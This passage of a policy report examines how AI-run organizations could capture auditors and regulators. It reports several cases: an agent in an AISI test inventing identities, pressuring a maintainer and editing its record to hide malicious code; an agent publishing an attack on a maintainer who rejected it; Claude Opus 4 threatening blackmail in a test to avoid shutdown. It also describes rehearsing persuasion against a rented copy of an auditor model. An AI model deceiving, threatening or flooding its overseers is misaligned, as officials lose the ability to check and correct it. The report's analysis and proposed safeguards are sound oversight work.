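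Using an auditor from a different developer should reduce this family bias but may leave many shared errors in place. In Hossain and colleagues' data, leading models from different developers were about as correlated as Gemini models were with one another. The bias can also persist across developers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favor models trained on text the judge had generated, and a company could train its model on a competitor's output.

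A rule could instead require the regulator, before an audit, to give the auditor's model and the auditee's model the same set of cases with known answers and count how often both make the same mistake. The regulator could reject an auditor whose errors overlapped too much with the auditee's. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving a model or family of models exclusively for evaluation, so that no system under test uses it. But it warns that the bias may persist because different models learn from much of the same text.

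### A counterpart to a contact ban

Legal systems have rules on private contact with judges and other decision-makers, and an AI auditor might need similar rules. A complete ban on replies from the company would have prevented the persuasion in the 150-case experiment, but it would also keep a company from correcting the auditor's mistakes. A narrower rule could let the company submit documents and answer specific questions, but not argue about the verdict. The auditor could also give the company a list of unmet requirements and keep its full reasoning private until the final verdict.

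The audit firm could check for persuasion by running a fresh copy of the auditor on the same evidence, including any new documents, but without the company's arguments. If the original had dropped its objection and the copy still objected, a human could read the exchange and decide whether the company's arguments justified the change. The check would miss errors that both make, because the copy would share the original's blind spots.

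Limits on replies during the audit would not stop a company from practicing beforehand. No company can rehearse on a perfect copy of a human auditor, but if the auditor is an AI model on the market, an AI-run company could rent the same model, test thousands of replies overnight and send only the one that works best. If each reply had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 72% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, since if nine replies fail to overcome an objection, a tenth may well fail too, but the company could also learn from each failure.

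None of the main independence clauses in California's 2026 laws limits what a company may show an AI auditor, how often the company may reply, or whether it may practice on the same model first. An auditor could make such practice less useful by keeping its instructions secret or by choosing at random among several models after the company has filed.

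## Persuasion, invented identities and pressure on human decision-makers

A company can also talk a human overseer out of an objection. Most insulation rules don't cover this, because they restrict what the overseen organization can give or withhold, such as a job or a fee. Hearing the organization's side is part of an overseer's work, but an argument becomes an influence channel when it changes her view more than its evidence justifies.

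In two cases from 2026, AI agents did more than argue. One invented people to support its request, and another publicly attacked the person who turned it down.

### Out-arguing debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, chatted with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

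The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and earned £30 an hour for researching them, and the best could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
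| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

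That lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, and their sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

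The experiment can't show whether speed, length or the number of claims mattered most, because the limits changed all three. A regulator could still restrict any of them. Courts already cap the length of legal briefs, and an agency could do the same for a company's replies to an inspection report. But a strict cap might also keep out useful evidence.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

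Most of these effects faded. After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but it was still larger than the human persuaders' effect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Even a temporary effect may matter to a regulator, because an inspector who closes a case the morning after a persuasive exchange may never reopen it.

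*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that AI chatbots were more persuasive than human advocates. But in its first experiment the humans appeared in a 30- to 60-second video, while the chatbots held a whole conversation, so the comparison favored the chatbots.

### Donors are not inspectors

An inspector who must decide whether a valve is safe should be harder to persuade than the people surveyed by Hackenburg and colleagues. The participants had signed up for paid surveys, and little depended on their answers. Policy questions also often have no single correct answer. The inspector can ask for the valve's test records or go and look at it, and she may have to defend her decision later.

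Knowing more about an issue may protect people a little against AI persuasion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But this lead only compares AI with human persuaders, so it doesn't show how easily either group was persuaded overall, and knowing a fair amount about a policy debate is very different from being a professional inspector.

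On the other hand, a participant could end the chat after two exchanges and never hear from the persuader again, while an inspector has to keep dealing with the company. If an AI runs the company, it can try a new argument with every filing and draw on a record of which explanations the inspector has accepted.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI system can persuade inspectors, auditors or officials to change a decision. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes the wider threat as "not yet systematically studied."

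The closest test on officials measured replies to emails rather than persuasion. In 2020, researchers sent 32,398 emails about political issues to roughly 7,200 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that overall reply rates differed by only 2%. Even a weak model could therefore get a legislator's office to answer an invented constituent, though getting a reply is much easier than getting a vote.

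Evidence from other professionals is more relevant to auditing. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 management consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its answer, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologized and flattered them but kept its conclusion. An auditor who questions a company's finance system could easily meet the same behavior, since asking follow-up questions is a large part of her job.

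The study recorded GPT-4's tactics, but Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants gave in. GPT-4 is also an old model, though the researchers' advice should still apply to newer ones. They recommend checking an answer outside the conversation, for example against the original documents, instead of asking the system to defend it.

Written explanations can have a similar effect without any conversation. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that researchers found AI-written explanations made people less likely to override a flawed recommendation, because they relied on the text instead of checking for themselves.

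Moone's *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (2026) covers a study of professional auditors motivated by the opposite worry, that experienced auditors may reject AI-supported advice from their own firms. The study doesn't test how auditors respond when AI-supported advice comes from a client that wants a clean report.

### Invented supporters

Overseers often give a claim more weight when people with no stake in it agree. An AI system can exploit this by inventing such people, which takes very little effort.

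The clearest example comes from a cybersecurity challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave several agents in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

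Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it did so because it kept looking for ways to complete its task. The agent chose its own methods and adapted them when they failed. A company could end up responsible for a similar campaign against an inspector even if its managers had only asked for the permit by Friday.

AISI ran the agents under unusual conditions, deliberately giving them internet access and disabling the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task without breaking the rules, although it misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and most of these actions came from one sustained effort. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. Scientific American reports that AISI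 declined its interview requests, but AISI plans an independent review by METR.

The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance kept an attempt from succeeding. A maintainer also loses almost nothing by rejecting a stranger's code, whereas an inspector who dismisses a genuine witness may miss a real danger.

Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant is trying to reopen a storage tank, and three engineers email the inspector to vouch for the repair. The inspector can look up each engineer's license and phone the engineer's firm on a number that did not come from the plant. These checks take longer than reading an email, and an agency with too few inspectors may skip them.

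### An attack after a rejection

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the task was reserved for human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

Willison's (2026) *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. The post named him and accused him of "gatekeeping," according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. It also claimed that he had closed the proposal because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors." That was close to the real reason, but the post hardly allowed that reserving some tasks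 for people might be sensible.

It is unclear how much a human directed the attack. The agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment." The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, and that the operator switched it between models from different developers. The operator claims not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication, and has apologized to Shambaugh.

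Outsiders can't easily check this account. In the title of its entry for *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the AI Incident Database says the agent "allegedly" published the post. 404 Media also urges caution about such agents in general, because a good deal of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people posing as AI.

The pressure on Shambaugh was the same whoever chose to apply it. It didn't work. The proposal stayed closed, and he publicized the episode himself. A junior inspector might react differently if the first search result for her name were an essay accusing her of prejudice. An AI-run organization could publish such an essay about every official who ruled against it, and officials who had seen essays about their colleagues might become more cautious before anyone wrote about them.

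More direct threats have appeared only in simulations. In a 2025 Anthropic test, for example, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional man's affair unless he canceled its shutdown. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, however, the researchers had set out to elicit blackmail and had closed off the model's other options.

### Affection for a system

People can also protect an AI system because they like it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described GPT-4o as a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

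Affection was only one of the users' reasons for protesting. Some preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in keeping subscribers happy. The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT by about six months, until February 2026, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o did anything to organize them.

OpenAI was deciding about its own product, not acting as an overseer, but a regulator that wanted to shut down a popular system could face the same protests, along with pressure from legislators who had received users' letters. Some of the regulator's staff might also be fond of the system. Rotating officials can interrupt the social ties behind Kwak's cultural capture, but it would do nothing about the influence of a system that both the old and new officials talk to every evening.

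An agency could reduce the problem by setting the conditions for a shutdown before a system becomes popular. It could then check whether the system had met those conditions, without considering how many people would miss it.

### Private contacts and lobbying

Existing law covers some of these tactics. In the United States, 5 U.S.C. § 557(d) applies to formal proceedings, in which an agency must base its decision on the record of a hearing. It bars an "interested person outside the agency" from communicating about the merits of the case with anyone likely to be involved in the decision, unless the communication is on the public record or the other parties have had reasonable notice of it.

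The law's definition of a person includes corporations, so a company can't avoid the ban by having an AI system write to the judge. The ban applies even to accurate messages, so a private 14-minute chat like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would break it even if every claim were true. If such a contact happens, the official must put it on the public record, where opponents can answer it. The agency may also rule against a party that knowingly broke the ban, although "knowingly" could be hard to prove if an AI system made the contact on its own initiative.

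But most oversight happens outside formal proceedings. The ban does not cover a routine bank examination, a plant inspection or a private audit, all of which depend on frequent private conversation. It also lets a company put as many arguments on the record as it likes. And because it protects agency members, judges and employees, it probably doesn't cover a message sent to an AI model that helps an agency make decisions.

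The Lobbying Disclosure Act has a different gap. It requires lobbyists, or the organizations that employ them, to register and report on their work. A lobbyist is an "individual" whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of her time for that client on lobbying over three months. An AI system is not an individual, so if it handles all of a company's letters to Congress, the company may have no lobbyist and nothing to register.

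The 20% test can miss lobbying even when people stay involved. In an invented example, a company's government relations manager works 480 hours a quarter and spends 120 of them, or 25%, on lobbying. An AI system takes over the research and drafting, and she then needs 24 hours, or 5%, to approve and send the letters. She no longer counts as a lobbyist, even if the company sends ten times as many letters as before. Congress could close this gap by basing registration on the number of contacts or what the company spends.

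The Act covers contacts with members of Congress, their staff and certain executive branch officials, most of them senior. Someone who writes to an ordinary bank examiner or plant inspector does not have to report it, so the Act is more relevant to campaigns in Congress like Fannie Mae's.

### Threats and false identities

Several US criminal laws cover threats or deception, but each leaves out some of the people or tactics involved here.

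| Federal law | What it forbids | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1505 | Using threats to influence a pending agency proceeding | Threats to private auditors |
| 18 U.S.C. § 875(d) | Threatening someone's reputation to extort money or another "thing of value" | Possibly, a demand only for a lenient decision |
| 18 U.S.C. § 912 | Posing as a federal official | Invented engineers, customers or programmers |
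| 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | Knowingly lying to the federal government about something material | Lies to private auditors or software maintainers |

Inventing the three engineers who vouched for the chemical plant's tank would probably fall under section 1001 if the inspector worked for a federal agency. Prosecutors would still have to show that somebody knowingly lied. As with bribery, that would be difficult if an AI system made up the engineers and no employee knew.

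The SEC's Rule 13b2-2, which covers audits of listed companies, deals with this better. It bars a company's directors and officers, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor if they "knew or should have known" that this could make the accounts materially misleading. A finance chief who ignored clear signs that the company's AI system was deceiving the auditor might therefore be liable. It is less clear whether the rule applies if no officer directed the system and there were no signs of the deception.

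A post like the one about Shambaugh would usually break none of these laws. Its target could sue for defamation only over a false statement of fact, not over a harsh opinion. A public official would also have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulative persuasion as such. Article 5, which has applied since February 2, 2025, prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

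The distortion only has to be the system's effect, not its objective, and the Act's preamble explains that nobody needs to have intended the harm. Article 5 is therefore better suited than the US criminal laws to a system that learned to deceive during training, although lawyers could argue about whether such a system acts "purposefully." The article would probably apply if the chemical plant used invented engineers to get a dangerous tank reopened. It probably wouldn't apply if the plant used them to excuse late paperwork, because the harm would be too small, or if the plant overwhelmed the inspector with true statements, because the statements wouldn't be deceptive.

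Most of Article 50's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026. One of them requires the company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A system that emails an inspector under an invented human name would break this rule. But the duty falls on the provider, so it applies less clearly if the plant rents a system that meets the rule and tells it to pose as an engineer. It also doesn't cover a letter that an AI system drafts and a manager signs.

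Knowing that a message comes from AI may not make people more resistant to it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Labels should work better against invented identities, because an inspector who knows that one AI system wrote all three engineers' emails has no reason to count them as three opinions.

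## Dependence on the overseen organization's information and tools

Most of what an overseer knows about an organization comes from that organization, and she may read it with software the organization supplies. She still has to read her emails even if she knows that an AI system wrote all of them. The organization can therefore influence her decisions without giving her anything, threatening her or winning an argument.

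*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) calls one form of this influence "information capture," in which an interested party gains control over a regulator's decisions by sending far more information than its message requires. Wagner's examples come mainly from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose rules on pollution and toxic chemicals involve a lot of technical detail.

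### How volume steers a regulator

When a US agency proposes a rule, it must consider all the comments it receives. But administrative law doesn't limit how much a company may send or require the company to edit it first, a gap that Wagner calls "filter failure." Courts do limit the length of briefs. In an interview that Wagner quotes, a trade association said that EPA's proposals and its own comments had filled about a foot and a half of bookshelf, but the court's limit forced it to cut its case to 100 pages. The association later conceded that it had been "just whining" about many of the issues it dropped.

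Information capture works partly by driving other participants away. A company with plenty of lawyers and engineers sends the agency long technical comments, follow-up memos and petitions. An environmental charity has to read them all, and it struggles to explain to donors why a dispute about valve tolerances matters. If the charity drops out, the agency loses a critic who would have pointed out the company's weak claims. Any lawsuit over the rule will then probably come from the company's side, so staff who want to finish the rule have a reason to give way to the company on some points.

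A job offer influences only an official who is tempted by it. Wagner argues that information capture works even on staff who are determined to resist, and even when the company isn't trying to manipulate anyone. An AI system trained to get a company's filings accepted could therefore cause information capture by accident.

Her account is about agencies writing rules, and some other overseers are less exposed to the problem. An auditor can refuse to sign until the client provides records the auditor can follow, but an agency can't refuse to consider a comment because it is tedious.

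### Four analysts and 2,000 filings

The effort of writing comments used to act as a crude filter on how many an agency received. In an invented example, an agency proposes a rule on storing solvents and gives four analysts 12 weeks to review the comments. At 40 hours a week each, they have 1,920 hours. Residents' groups send 100 filings, each of which takes three hours to read properly.

| | Lawyers write the company's filings | AI writes the company's filings |
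|---|---|---|
| Cost per filing | $12,000 | $50 |
| Number of company filings | 50 | 2,000 |
| Total cost to the company | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Hours needed to read all filings, including the residents' | 450 | 6,300 |
| Hours available | 1,920 | 1,920 |

AI cuts the company's spending to a sixth and lets it create more than three times as much work as the analysts can do. If the analysts divide their time equally, each filing gets 55 minutes, including those from the residents, who did not cause the overload.

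The analysts could use software to group filings that make the same argument, which would help with 2,000 copies of one letter but less if each filing raised a different technical point. They could also skim most of the company's filings, but if they missed a serious objection, a court might later strike down the rule because the agency had ignored it.

### Which channels experts see in AI policy

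Companies run by people already use information to influence regulators. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, research and civil society in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table compares some of the experts' answers with the five familiar channels: future employment, familiarity, fees, budgets and removal.

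| Type of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Closest familiar channel |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or framing which problems matter | 15 | None |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 | None |
| Academic capture, such as funding research | 10 | Fee dependence, loosely |
| Information management, such as withholding data | 9 | None |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 | Familiarity, loosely |
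| Donations and gifts | 4 | None, though other laws restrict them |
| Information overload | 1 | None |
| Private threats | 0 | Threat of removal, loosely |

The revolving door most closely matches one of the five. The experts disagreed about how much it mattered in AI policy at the time, but some expected it to grow once governments had AI rules to enforce. None suggested that companies were trying to influence how governments set up or fund their agencies.

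These answers don't show that the older insulation rules block the wrong channels. The interviews covered policymaking, where a company wants to shape a rule that applies to everyone. A job offer or a threat to an overseer's budget is more useful to a company when an official is about to decide that company's case, and few such cases existed in AI in early 2024. Most of the experts also didn't think industry had already captured US policy.

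Only one expert mentioned information overload, which is some evidence that Wagner's mechanism was not a major problem in AI policy at the time. That expert pointed to the many industry comments on a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But there were few binding AI rules to flood with comments then, and writing thousands of distinct comments was harder than it is now.

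*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The two most common categories were influence on public debate and research, and evasion of existing law. The counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. The two readers of each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and settled the rest by discussion.

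The list includes the revolving door, bribery and political contributions, but has no separate entry for sending a regulator too much information or for supplying its tools. Birhane and colleagues do cite research on supplying tools, which found that partnerships with technology companies can make government agencies dependent on those companies.

Both studies describe human-run companies, so many of the gaps that an AI-run organization could use are old. Lawmakers left some open on purpose because regulators need to hear from industry.

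### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

A vote in Southern California shows how hard it can be to measure the influence of mass comments. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District considered two rules that would have added fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), public records show that the district received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. The district normally gets a handful of comments on an agenda item. The board rejected the rules 7–5.

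The district's cybersecurity team asked a few of the supposed senders whether they had written or authorized the emails. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the investigation. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and the district drew no firm conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If each supporter sent one email, real supporters could have sent all 20,000 at a response rate of about 4%.

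Despite the reprint's headline, the investigation also could not establish how the campaign had used AI, though CiviClick offers a tool that helps people write individual letters. The consultant Matt Klink, who organized the campaign, said it had made it easy for residents to voice concerns about the cost of the rules. He did not say who had paid for the campaign.

Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But the rules might have failed even without the emails, because the board faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and about 250 people joined the meeting. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, board members from Orange County who opposed the rules emphasized the speakers and the cost to households.

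This case also differs from information capture as Wagner describes it. An email objecting to a higher price is easy to understand, so the main pressure came from the number of emails. Elected board members have good reason to care how many people object, so false names would be very damaging. ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결* reports the district's spokeswoman as saying that no clear rule allows the district to exclude AI-generated comments. California's 2019 Bot Act wouldn't help much, because it covers only undisclosed bots that try to influence a sale or an election.

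A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. A Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), cites an investigation in which 10 residents denied sending emails that bore their names and opposed clean air rules. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company funded a group accused of using AI to oppose a heat pump rule there. The payment alone doesn't show that Chevron knew of any forged emails.

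An agency could ask each commenter to confirm by email that the comment is theirs, although some genuine commenters would not bother. A poll would be a better guide to public opinion, because a random sample of 600 residents has a margin of error of about four percentage points, while 20,000 volunteered emails may mainly reflect which side ran the better campaign.

### One-dollar licenses

In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to the whole US federal executive branch for $1 per agency for a year (OpenAI, *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). The offer included agencies that might one day have to investigate the company. Within a week, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025).

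*Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wakeman, 2025) reports that Ask Sage, a competitor, filed protests against both agreements. Ask Sage claimed that they broke pricing and competition rules and would lead to vendor lock-in, making it hard for agencies to switch suppliers. Ask Sage had business to lose, but lock-in is a reasonable worry because staff learn one system, build their templates and procedures around it, and may give up other ways of doing the work.

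The cheap deals were due to expire on September 30, 2026. GSA announced a new agreement under which agencies would pay OpenAI for what they use, at a 50% discount, for 27 months from October 1. The federal technology news site FedScoop reported in September that GSA had not announced plans to renew the Claude deal or a similar one for Google's Gemini.

FedScoop also reports GSA's estimate that such offers had saved $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee, and if GSA measured the savings against normal prices, agencies would have to find roughly that much more if the discounts ended. Nothing in these reports shows that either company wanted lenient treatment from a regulator. Companies often sell cheaply at first to win customers, and agencies may do their jobs better with good software. But an agency could worry about losing its tools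 even if the supplier never intended to influence it.

### Why gift rules miss a discount to an agency

Federal ethics rules generally bar executive-branch employees from accepting gifts from a company that their agency regulates or does business with, except for small gifts of up to $20 at a time and $50 a year from one source. The rules are meant to stop officials from benefiting personally, but a software license gives an official a tool for work, and the rules expressly exclude anything the government obtains under a contract. An EPA inspector could therefore break the rules by accepting a $50 dinner from a chemical company, even though her agency could lawfully accept a software discount worth millions from the same company.

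The federal bribery statute could still apply if an official agreed to treat a company leniently in return for a discount, but an ordinary discount involves no such agreement.

Another law, the Antideficiency Act, bars federal agencies from accepting "voluntary services" except in certain emergencies or where another law allows it. Congress wanted to stop people from working for the government without a contract and then demanding payment. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on spending law, has long read the ban to allow free services if the provider agrees in writing beforehand not to ask for payment. A contract that fixes the price at $1 would probably address the same concern.

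The ban protects the government from unexpected bills for past work. With cheap software, the danger is that the agency will be charged more for future work once it can't easily manage without the software. A related principle stops agencies from supplementing their budgets with outside money unless Congress has authorized it. A steep discount has a similar effect, because the agency gets more than its budget would normally buy, but a rule against discounts would make the government pay more than it needs to.

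### When the company writes the records and supplies the reader

Rules on filings assume that the sender is a human whose time is expensive and that a human reads what arrives. In an AI-run organization, the expense of human time would no longer limit how much is filed. An overseer could respond by having AI read the filings, but she would then depend on whoever supplied the AI.

Suppose AI systems run a freight railway and write its maintenance records. The safety inspector receives 40,000 pages a year, and the railway gives her free use of an assistant that answers questions about them. She asks whether crews tested the brakes on schedule. The assistant correctly replies that they completed 99.7% of 20,000 tests on time. But all 60 late tests involved the same batch of wagons, a pattern she might have noticed if she had read the test reports herself.

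Nobody lied to her, so laws against false statements would probably not apply. The assistant might have learned in training that giving a reassuring percentage tends to end the conversation.

Human employees also create records that they don't intend an overseer to see, such as the emails and handwritten notes that exposed Fannie Mae's lobbying. An AI-run railway might have few such informal records. The AI could write every record to satisfy an inspector and keep no record of the alternatives it rejected.

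If an agency used an AI developer's own model to investigate that developer, the developer could change or withdraw the model. Unless the contract and technical controls prevented it, the developer could also see the agency's questions and learn what the investigators suspected. California's SB 813 addresses whether an auditor has "operational dependence" on the company it assesses, but only for auditors that the state designates.

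### Limits on filings

Wagner suggests limiting the length of filings and recording all contacts between agency staff and interested parties. In the solvent example, limiting the company to 10 filings would cut the analysts' reading from 6,300 hours to 330. If the limit kept out something important, the agency could ask for more detail.

Companies could also evade a limit through subsidiaries and trade associations, as Wagner recognizes. AI would make this easier by writing a separate filing for each one. A limit would have to cover a whole corporate group and anyone it pays to comment. Agency staff would then have to spend some of the time it saved them tracing those connections.

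Another option is to charge filers for the time staff spend reading their filings. US agencies can already charge people who request government records for some of the cost of finding and copying them. If an agency charged $300 for each filing beyond the first few, to cover three hours of staff time at $100 an hour, 2,000 filings would bring in about $600,000, enough to pay for the extra reading. But a fee that a rich company might consider a bargain could be too high for a residents' group, so the agency would need to exempt small groups.

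Wagner also proposes having a small team of agency experts write a first draft before any interested party can contact them, so that the agency would have its own view of the problem before the filings arrived. This would work less well for an inspection, because an inspector can't form a view of a railway without the railway's records.

### Raw logs and independent tools

An overseer can reduce her dependence on the organization's reports by getting the raw logs, such as the original sensor readings and the instructions that AI systems sent one another. The railway could send these to her agency as it created them, so that it could not rewrite them later. But raw logs are much longer than reports, so she would have even more to review. They also contain trade secrets, and the agency would have to pay to store them securely.

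The inspector could manage the volume by checking a random sample. If 1% of the railway's records were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false record about 95% of the time. She would still have to recognize that the record was false, for instance by examining the wagon herself, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings. A random sample is also likely to miss a single crucial record, such as the one report of a cracked axle.

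Someone or some model has to interpret even accurate logs. The overseer's agency could rent a model from a company it does not oversee, or run one on its own computers, where the original developer couldn't change or withdraw it. This would cost more than accepting a free assistant, and the independent model might be less capable. It might also make some of the same mistakes, since models from different developers share many errors. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise and public AI infrastructure within government, which would reduce dependence on industry but require steady funding from a legislature that companies can lobby.

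An agency can make a commercial tool safer by insisting on a contract that fixes the price for several years, requires advance notice of changes, and lets the agency move its data to another supplier. It should also make sure its staff remember how to work without the tool. For example, inspectors could review one case in 20 by hand. Those cases would take longer, but the agency could compare the inspectors' findings with the tool's summaries, and it would still have people who knew how to read the records if the supplier raised its price.
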